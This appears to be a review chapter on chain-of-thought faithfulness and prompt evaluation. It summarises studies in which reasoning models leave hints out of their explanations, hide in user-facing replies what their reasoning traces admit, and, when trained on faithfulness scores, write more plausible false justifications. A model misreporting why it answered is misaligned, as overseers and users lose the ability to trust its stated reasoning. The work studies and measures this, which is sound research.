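In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2%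 of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the test more widely.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. So the low rates reported in 2025 don't hold for all reasoning models. Exact comparisons are risky, though, because the rate depends on how mentions of the hint are detected. In related work, Young applied three automatic detection methods to the same outputs and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

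The rate also doesn't account for how often hints change the answer. A model that switches 50 answers and mentions the hint in 25 of them has a higher rate (50%) than one that switches 10 and mentions it in 3 (30%), but it fails to mention the hint 25 times rather than 7.

The results also depend heavily on which text researchers check. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace but not in the reply that a user sees. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The reply therefore omitted the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

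Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found solutions in which models took plainly illogical shortcuts without saying so. The researchers had the models grade their own solutions in a separate session to see whether they could recognise these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 of its solutions in which a person had confirmed an error. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so the 13 correct flags are much weaker evidence that it recognised the errors than they would be alone.

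### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of five sentences, the other four probably didn't affect that answer.

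In a second test they changed one sentence to contain a mistake, then had the model continue from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct share with at least four is 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The correct option was actually slightly closer to 6%.)

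The table shows roughly how often each change altered the answer, averaged over the places where they could make it.

| Task | Text cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
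| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model almost always reached the same answer regardless of changes to its reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show how much a model relies on the reasoning it writes.

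Two further tests checked for computation that the written reasoning doesn't show. Replacing the text with dots did not improve accuracy, though some later models do benefit from filler. Rewording the text barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that these models encoded useful hidden information in their choice of words.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also relied on reasoning less when doing sums, and reliance fell as the sums got easier. This would be expected if models rely on reasoning mainly when they need it. Today's much stronger models may still rely on their reasoning, because people now give them much harder problems. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths doubled when it could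 reason first, so many of those answers must have depended on the reasoning.

Reliance is also different from faithfulness, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A model could rely on reasoning text that misdescribes why the model chose that line of argument.

A model can bypass its written reasoning and answer correctly even when that reasoning is wrong. Li and colleagues, whose sorting of questions by difficulty was described earlier, checked 50 outputs from Llama 3.1-8B on each of six datasets. On Saparov and He's PrOntoQA, 17 of the 50 outputs had wrong reasoning and a right answer. ProofWriter, another logic dataset, had 7 such outputs, and the other four datasets had at most one each. Li and colleagues also traced which parts of the input influenced the output, and found that the model often recovered facts from the question that its reasoning had left out.

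*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changes the model instead of the text. The researchers train the model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. The steps that mattered most by this test were not ones that people found plausible, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers can't judge faithfulness.

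### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint doesn't always make reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so it may be incomplete without being false. They used three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in the exemplars and the suggested option in the question. Under the usual test, at least 80% of the reasoning from three small models counted as unfaithful.

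They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. So some of these texts affected the answer, although in most settings the majority did not. The unlearning test showed an effect more often. For Llama 3.2-3B, at least half of the texts it could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

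Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 outputs per question. From those that switched to the hinted option, they estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs would mention the hint, for $k$ up to 32. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3-4B at 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that single outputs are incomplete. But this measure can only rise with more samples. If each output has an independent chance $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q$ at only 13%, that is 89% for 16 samples, yet a user who reads one output would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the black squares and the metadata, extra samples barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

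Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $r$ the reasoning the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $r_h$ the reasoning the model writes for that. If $p_h$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted option, the two effects are

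$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, r) - p_h(x, r)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, r_h) - p_h(x, r)\big]$$

One test adds the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it. Another leaves out the hint but inserts the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 5% of the time with neither change. If adding only the hint raises this to 15%, the hint's direct effect is 10 points. If swapping only the reasoning raises it to 45%, the hint's indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 40 points.

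Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. But in Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

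This is good evidence that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the text is faithful. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for (B), and the argument then leads it to answer (B), the indirect effect is large even though the text omits the reason the argument was one-sided. Some of the effect may also come from a sentence in the reasoning that states the answer, which a small model could copy.

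The method for detecting mentions was also weak. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether each text mentioned the hint, and they report that its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. Their narrower claim, that a missing mention doesn't prove unfaithfulness, seems right. But an explanation that leaves out the decisive influence still has a serious fault, whether or not it is called unfaithful.

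### Copying the last line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much models copy a stated answer. Garcia gave models GSM8K problems with ready-made solutions and asked for the answer, then corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping operations and adding one to numbers. The solutions normally end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B with and without that line.

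| Solution | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without it | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

The original test mostly measured what happens when someone changes the stated answer. With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points, which would normally suggest that the answer depends most on the final steps. Without the line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and the middle became the most sensitive part.

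Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. Accuracy was as follows.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line affected accuracy more than the steps did, but the steps also mattered. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised the 3B model's accuracy from 2% to 40%.

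When the reasoning had correct steps but a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B gave that wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 6% for the 14B version and 1% for the 32B version. Other 14B models gave the wrong answer more often, with Phi-4 doing so 30% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. A more emphatic wrong ending raised the 7B figure to 100%, ignoring minus signs that the model added to its answers, so model sizes can only be compared using the same wording. Garcia didn't test models above 32B.

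When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a line before the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Even when Qwen2.5-3B had written the preceding steps itself, it followed a wrong final line 69% of the time.

These results don't mean that the models had chosen their answers before they wrote the steps. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B solve 200 problems and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before any steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end, so it needed the steps to work out the answer. But once an answer had been written, a small model mostly copied it instead of checking it against the steps. This is harmless in ordinary use, where the model writes the last line itself and that line usually follows from the steps.

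Garcia presents the first table as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' method, but the procedures differ. Lanham and colleagues had the model continue from each mistake, so it could carry the error into a new final line. Garcia left the rest of the solution unchanged, so the final line was still correct even when the mistake came near the start. Garcia's result is a strong objection to studies that corrupt fixed text, but it applies less to the test in which the model rewrites the rest of the solution. However, the test that cuts the reasoning short can also remove a stated answer.

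Changing the format also introduced errors. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral replacement, its accuracy on intact solutions still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. Among the 76 problems it solved both with and without the answer line, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it. This supports the main finding, but only for problems selected after the results were known.

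### When deleting the answer changes little

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) got results that look quite different. They also gave models fixed reasoning to read, but used newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and three sets of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, logic and medicine. Deleting every sentence that stated an answer made no detectable difference to accuracy on two of the datasets and lowered it by about half a point on the third. As they cut more text from the end, accuracy fell steadily, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed.

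Much of this is compatible with Garcia's results. Removing the answer line from intact solutions barely affected Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy either (97.0% and 96.0%). The 19-fold figure describes the effect of corrupting the text after that removal. Garcia also gave a model growing portions of correct solutions, and its accuracy also rose gradually, from 2% with no steps to 5%, 27%, 53% and 77% after one to four steps, and 99% with the whole solution.

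The apparent conflict comes mostly from comparing deletion with contradiction. A model can work from the remaining text when the answer is missing, but a wrong answer gives it something false to copy. Wang and Wei came closest to testing contradiction by replacing words from the right option with words from a wrong one throughout the reasoning. The models then chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time, but these edits left much of the argument intact and didn't add a final line stating the wrong answer.

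The type of task probably also matters. Reasoning about a multiple-choice question often goes through the options one by one, so each sentence can count for or against an answer, whereas in a maths problem the answer may not appear until the last calculation. But the task can't fully explain the difference, because Garcia's small models also followed a wrong final line on 76% of 150 commonsense questions. Newer or more capable models may copy less. Adding wrong final lines to Wang and Wei's reasoning, with the same models, would show how much of the difference is due to the models.

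Wang and Wei also found that the models hardly needed the reasoning to be in order. In one set-up, accuracy was 49.9% without reasoning, 84.2% with it, and 83.5% with its sentences shuffled. Accuracy fell to 78.3% when blocks of three words were shuffled, and to 69.6% when all the words were. Encyclopaedia passages on the same topic brought almost no gain, so the benefit came from something specific to the reasoning. When reading a finished text, these models seem to collect relevant information instead of following an argument from start to finish. Order could still matter a great deal while a model is writing, because each step then has to come from the ones before it.

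### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model really decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. *Position* (2026) defines faithfulness in these terms, as a match between the model's behaviour on altered inputs and what its reasoning implies. For example, if the reasoning gives low income as the reason for rejecting a loan, raising the income should change the decision.

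*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a looser version of this idea to compare types of explanation. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same encyclopaedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of its answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

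| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The same kind of evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

Steps written before the answer helped by far the most, improving predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points. But they also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama, and is not evidence that the steps reveal its process. The steps contained useful information about the passage, such as the fact that it never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and any competent model would respond to that.

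The prompts also asked for concise justifications but not for concise steps, so the justifications and steps may have contained different amounts of information. The second question was another question about the passage, not a test of a rule stated in the explanation. The remaining 6 points may reflect something specific to Llama. If so, the reasoning is somewhat informative about the model, but much less than the headline gain suggests.

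### Better faithfulness scores, same wrong answer

Researchers can also use faithfulness scores to train models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled 40 reasoning texts per question from each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the texts with one faithfulness test, such as cutting them short. A text scored well if damaging it greatly lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then trained each model towards its highest-scoring text for each question. The study is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

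One question is which wheel would stop a car fastest, with wet, worn, missing or disengaged brake pads as the options. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that dry pads work best, which wasn't an option, and then chose wet ones. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose wet ones again. The answer was wrong both times, but the score on the cutting test rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Cutting the new text has a bigger effect because its false claim about water supports the answer better than the earlier reasoning did.

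Sun and colleagues examined the 15 questions with the largest gains on more than one test. The model answered 4 of them wrong. These are hand-picked extremes. Overall, training raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points on average on the science questions and barely changed it on the logic questions. The brake-pad case shows that a model can raise its score by writing a more plausible justification for its answer, because the score rewards agreement between the text and the answer.

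Training on one test often failed to improve results on the others. Across the four tests that damage the text, a gain on one carried over to another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training models to respond to added mistakes made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Gains from training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science and 23 of 25 on logic. If all these tests measured a single property, gains should carry over more consistently.

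### What a change of prompt reveals

New exemplars can change both the reasoning text and the answer, even if the change in the text doesn't cause the change in the answer. Mediation analysis can separate these effects for a prompt just as it does for a hint. Let $E$ be the old exemplars and $E'$ the new ones, and let $r$ and $r'$ be the texts the model writes with each. Comparing $p(a \mid E, x, r')$ with $p(a \mid E, x, r)$ gives the effect of changing only the text. Comparing $p(a \mid E', x, r)$ with $p(a \mid E, x, r)$ gives the effect of changing only the exemplars.

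Zaman and Srivastava came close to such an experiment by placing the black squares in the exemplars as well as in the question. Much of the squares' effect on the answers came through the reasoning, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned them. A prompt can therefore change an answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the part of the prompt responsible.

If a prompt only makes the reasoning clearer, more detailed or more like a person's, that is evidence of a change in how the model writes. The model may also be reaching its answer differently, or it may be reaching the same answer in the same way and describing the process differently. The second possibility is quite likely on easy questions, since models often give the same answer regardless of the steps they write. A change in the steps is much more likely to affect the answer on problems that a model can't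 solve without them, but it takes an experiment to show that it did.

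## How should a prompted model be evaluated?

Two prompts can score differently for reasons unrelated to how well the model works out its answers. For example, one prompt's outputs may be easier to mark, or someone may have chosen that prompt after seeing the test scores. An evaluator can rule out most of these explanations, but ruling out some of them requires planning before the test.

### Cross exemplars with steps

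Testing all four combinations of exemplars and steps separates their effects. Kojima and colleagues' MultiArith scores for text-davinci-002, given earlier, can be arranged this way:

| | Direct answer | Steps first | Gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 17.7% | 78.7% | 61.0 |
| Eight exemplars | 33.8% | 93.0% | 59.2 |
| Gain from exemplars | 16.1 | 14.3 | |

Here the two effects were nearly independent. Exemplars added 16.1 points without steps and 14.3 with them, an interaction (the difference between those gains) of only −1.8 points. On another task, exemplars might help only when the model also writes steps. Testing only the prompt with neither (17.7%) and the prompt with both (93.0%) would not reveal that.

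This design still has a confound, because an instruction produced the steps in the first row and the exemplars produced them in the second. A stricter version crosses three kinds of exemplar (none, answers only, worked steps) with two instructions (answer immediately, reason first), which makes six prompts. With a reasoning model, the second factor is whether reasoning is on or off.

The evaluator should then read some outputs to check that the model followed each prompt's instructions. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) had models decide whether a design element fulfils a software requirement. One prompt told GPT-4o mini to reason about the link and then answer with only yes or no. The model found 56% of the real links with this prompt and 69% with the same prompt without that instruction. But the reported output limit was one token, which left no room for written reasoning,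 so the result doesn't show whether reasoning steps help.

### Test several wordings and sets of exemplars

Alturayeif and colleagues' study also shows how much depends on which exemplars go into the prompt. Their main dataset pairs 22 requirements for a NASA instrument with 53 design elements. Only 45 of the 1,166 pairs are real links. They scored models with F2, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported links that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of real links that the model reports), and gives recall more weight:

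$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

One study tested GPT-4o mini with five random sets of exemplars at each of three sizes. Every set had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

| Exemplars | F2 with each set, lowest to highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.56, 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.54, 0.59, 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.52, 0.59, 0.59, 0.59, 0.61 | 0.58 |

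Seven of the 15 exemplar sets beat the zero-shot prompt and eight did worse, so a researcher who tried only one set could have concluded that exemplars help or that they hurt. A better evaluation draws and runs several sets and reports the range as well as the mean. Even five sets may not be enough, because the mean for two exemplars has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.59, which includes the zero-shot score.

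A prompt's wording also affects its results. Adding the word "directly" to the question "Does (2) fulfill (1)?" raised GPT-4o mini's precision from 0.38 to 0.49 without changing its recall. The final prompt kept that word. When Llama 3.1 8B was given this prompt without exemplars, it reported almost no links and got an F2 of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for a prompt developed on Llama. Alturayeif and colleagues attribute the low score to "directly", but the two prompts also differ in whether they mention an aerospace system.

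When evaluators try many prompts, the highest score is partly due to luck. They should therefore choose prompts on one set of questions and test them on another. Alturayeif and colleagues took exemplars from 40% of their pairs, chose the wording on 20% and ran the final test on the other 40%. Their chosen wording scored 0.70 on the pairs used to choose it and 0.57 on the test pairs.

They were less careful with exemplars. They used the test pairs to compare several ways of selecting exemplars. The best result, 0.68, came from two exemplars chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The same method scored 0.54 with either four or six exemplars, slightly below random selection in both cases. They then reported 0.68 as their system's result on this dataset, so that figure is probably too high.

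### Check token limits and cost

Truncation at a token limit probably lowered some of the ScienceQA and IneqMath scores described earlier, and it still happens with the strongest models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. With search, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem and gave no valid answer, although it solved the same problem without search.

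The limit on output length should be the same for every prompt and high enough that outputs rarely reach it. Evaluators should also report how many outputs were cut off under each prompt. Counting these as wrong is reasonable, since a user would get no answer, but readers need to know that the limit caused these failures.

A fair comparison also accounts for cost, since the same budget could pay for several direct answers and a majority vote. Token counts alone can be a misleading measure of cost. In Chandra and colleagues' runs with web search, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 25 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, but its whole run cost $37, compared with $116 for Astra's.

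### Check the marking by hand

Answer extraction has to work equally well for every prompt. Suppose two prompts both get 70% of questions right, but the extraction program misses 2% of the right answers under one prompt and 8% under the other. The reported scores are 68.6% and 64.4%, a gap of more than 4 points that comes entirely from extraction errors. A similar error made few-shot prompts look better on GSM8K than they were.

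To catch errors in how a program extracts answers, a person can read about 100 outputs from each prompt, including some that the program marked right and some that it marked wrong. The person picks out each final answer without knowing what the program extracted. If the person and the program agree on all 100, the program's extraction error rate is unlikely to be above 3%.

Some answers are hard to mark even when the program finds them. Physicists can write one formula in many equivalent ways, and a model asked to judge whether two formulas match might get it wrong. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by adding numerical values to their problems and marking the resulting number. After the final runs, they found that two problems didn't specify a convention, so they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

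### Check the answer key

The answer key can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had answered several problems incorrectly, but when the experts who wrote those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle mistakes. Astra's answer was right in every such case. Its final score with web search was 49 out of 50. On a test of that size, each error in the key can lower a model's score by 2 percentage points.

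Rechecking only the answers that a program marked wrong biases the evaluation, because it can only raise a score. A wrong answer that matches a wrong key stays marked as right. An evaluator who rechecks only the new prompt's errors will also favour that prompt. It is safer to have an expert solve a random sample of questions again, along with those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The expert shouldn't know which prompt produced which answer, and any correction should apply to every prompt's outputs.

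### Compare prompts question by question

Suppose prompts A and B are tested on the same 500 questions. B fixes 30 of A's errors but makes 22 new ones.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 328 | 22 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 120 |

A gets 350 right (70.0%) and B gets 358 (71.6%), a gain of 1.6 points. The 448 questions on which the prompts agree can't show which is better. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of the other 52 would be as likely to favour A as B, like 52 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 30 to 22 would be:

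$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-22)^2}{30+22} = \frac{64}{52} \approx 1.23, \qquad p \approx 0.27$$

A split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time by chance, so the data do not show an improvement. They don't show that the prompts are equal either, because the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1.2 to +4.4 points. With 52 changed answers, B would have needed a split of at least 34 to 18 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

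The same gain can be much stronger evidence if fewer answers change. If B had fixed 8 errors and made no new ones, accuracy would also have risen by 1.6 points, but eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The two accuracy figures would be the same in both cases, so papers should also report how many errors were fixed and how many new ones were made.

An evaluator needs a large test to detect a small gain. If answers kept changing at the same rates as in the example, the test would need roughly 3,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

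When very few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In Chandra and colleagues' runs with web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, including all 46 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, so the split is 3 to 0. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 25% of the time, so this test doesn't establish that Astra is better. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34, the split is 15 to 0, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

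Rerunning the same questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. Alturayeif and colleagues ran their prompts up to 25 times and tested whether scores differed between runs. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they report that a prompt written for that model raised the best F2 from 0.56 to 0.61, with a p-value of 0.0000. But their test pairs contain only about 18 real links, and the difference in recall amounts to about two of them. The p-value shows that the gap would probably recur on the same pairs, but not that it would appear on new ones.

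When there are several runs or sets of exemplars, the evaluator can average each question's results for each prompt and then compare the prompts question by question. McNemar's test no longer applies, because it needs each result to be either right or wrong. The evaluator can instead resample whole questions many times, recalculating the gain each time, to get a confidence interval for the gain.

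### Have people rate the reasoning blind

The reasoning text needs its own scores, because answer accuracy does not measure its quality. Researchers usually judge other scoring methods by comparing them with expert ratings, but these ratings are slow to collect, and experts disagree. Raters should see the texts in random order without knowing which prompt or model produced them. This makes them less likely to favour the prompt they expect to win, though a distinctive style can still reveal the source.

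*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to do the rating. Its 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours in total grading proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Each expert graded problems in their own field, marked where the errors were, and justified the score in writing. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. A valid proof got full credit even if it differed from the reference solution.

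Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge a text. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, raters could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. Less than 3% of the proofs ended up marked as uncertain.

The raters' agreement with each other should be part of the results. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of texts, they would agree on 82% even if they chose which texts to pass at random. Actual agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44.

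Agreement between human evaluators varies a lot with the task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people who judged whether answers were accurate. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), two people ranked three translations of each mathematical statement into formal language. Their rankings matched for 38% of competition statements and 22% of a harder set, compared with about 17% expected by chance. They agreed on about 70% of pairs of translations.

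### Check each step

A step-level check shows where the reasoning went wrong, which a single grade for the whole text doesn't. A person or a model compares each step with the question and the steps before it. This catches false steps that a grader might miss because the conclusion is good.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on this task. The model checked 100 outputs against 664 criteria and named the step each criterion concerned. It agreed with human labels on whether the output met the criterion in 89.3% of cases (kappa 0.76). When the model and the human raters both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so independent raters might agree less.

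Narrow questions also seem to work better than broad ones. Sheng and colleagues compared their separate judges for each type of fault with one model that judged whole solutions. On 80 examples, the single model agreed with human labels much less often.

### Use reference-free metrics with care

Some automatic metrics need no human explanation to compare with. They check the reasoning text against the question and against itself. One such set of metrics is part of ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues. Let $r_i$ be the steps of the reasoning and $x_j$ the sentences of the question. Two of the metrics use

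$$\text{alignment}(r_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \max_j \cos(r_i, x_j)\Big], \qquad \text{self-consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p_{\text{contr}}(r_i, r_j)$$

ROSCOE's alignment metric compares embeddings to find steps that have little to do with the question. Its self-consistency metric uses a classifier to estimate the probability $p_{\text{contr}}$ that two steps contradict each other, and the pair with the highest probability determines the score. Other ROSCOE metrics check for repetition, contradictions of the question, and poor grammar.

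Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, divide each step into premises and a conclusion. One metric is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. In the step "gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth", for example, the premise never says that the moon orbits the earth. Another metric measures how much a step raises the probability of the model's answer $a$, roughly

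$$\text{gain}(r_i) = \log p(a \mid r_1, \dots, r_i) - \log p(a \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

This detects padding, because a step that repeats an earlier one adds almost nothing. But $a$ is the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right, so a persuasive step towards a wrong answer can score well.

Prasad and colleagues compared these metrics with human judgements using Somers' D. Somers' D is the share of text pairs that a metric orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, counting only pairs that people judged differently. The GSM8K texts came from a 175-billion-parameter model, and the DROP texts, which answer questions about a passage, came from GPT-3.

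| Metric | GSM8K, overall quality | GSM8K, arithmetic errors | DROP, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ROSCOE (best group) | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| ReCEval (better group) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore had no reference text, so they compared the reasoning with the question. A value of 0.36 means that the metric orders about 68% of pairs correctly. Even that overstates its performance, because the researchers calculated several versions of each metric and reported the highest correlation. Metrics detect artificial errors much better than real mistakes. ReCEval, for example, reached 0.89 for hallucinated statements inserted into correct reasoning.

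These scores should also be interpreted differently on different datasets. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95 would detect repetition in one dataset but flag nearly every text in another, including those without repetition. The scores are therefore safer for comparing prompts on one dataset than for judging whether a text is good.

Length can distort even that comparison. Several of the metrics give a text the score of its worst step, so longer texts are more likely to get a low score by chance. If each good step has a 5% chance of scoring badly by mistake, 19% of four-step texts and 46% of twelve-step texts will have at least one such step. A prompt that makes the model write more steps could therefore lower its score without making its reasoning worse.

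### Test model-based judges before trusting them

A language model can also grade the reasoning. The evaluator gives this judge the question, the text and a set of criteria, and it returns a score. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025), for example, had judges rate answers to science questions from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including coherence, correctness and completeness.

Current models can be about as reliable as people at judging final answers. The best judges in *Judge's Verdict* agreed with human raters at kappas of 0.78 to 0.82. Reasoning is harder to judge. Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven judges on their university-level proofs, and the table shows three of them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

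| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.) DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. Stricter criteria barely changed its agreement with the experts.

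Newer models may be better judges, but that needs testing on the task in question. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, three experienced graders mark every graduate-level proof because the researchers don't consider a model judge reliable enough on its own.

A judge like GPT-5.2 Pro also makes real differences look smaller. If it passes 91% of sound texts and 38% of flawed ones, a 10-point rise in the share of sound texts raises its pass rate by only about 5 points. If $m$ is the share of texts it passes, $s$ the share of sound texts it passes and $f$ the share of flawed texts it passes, the true share of sound texts is

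$$t = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

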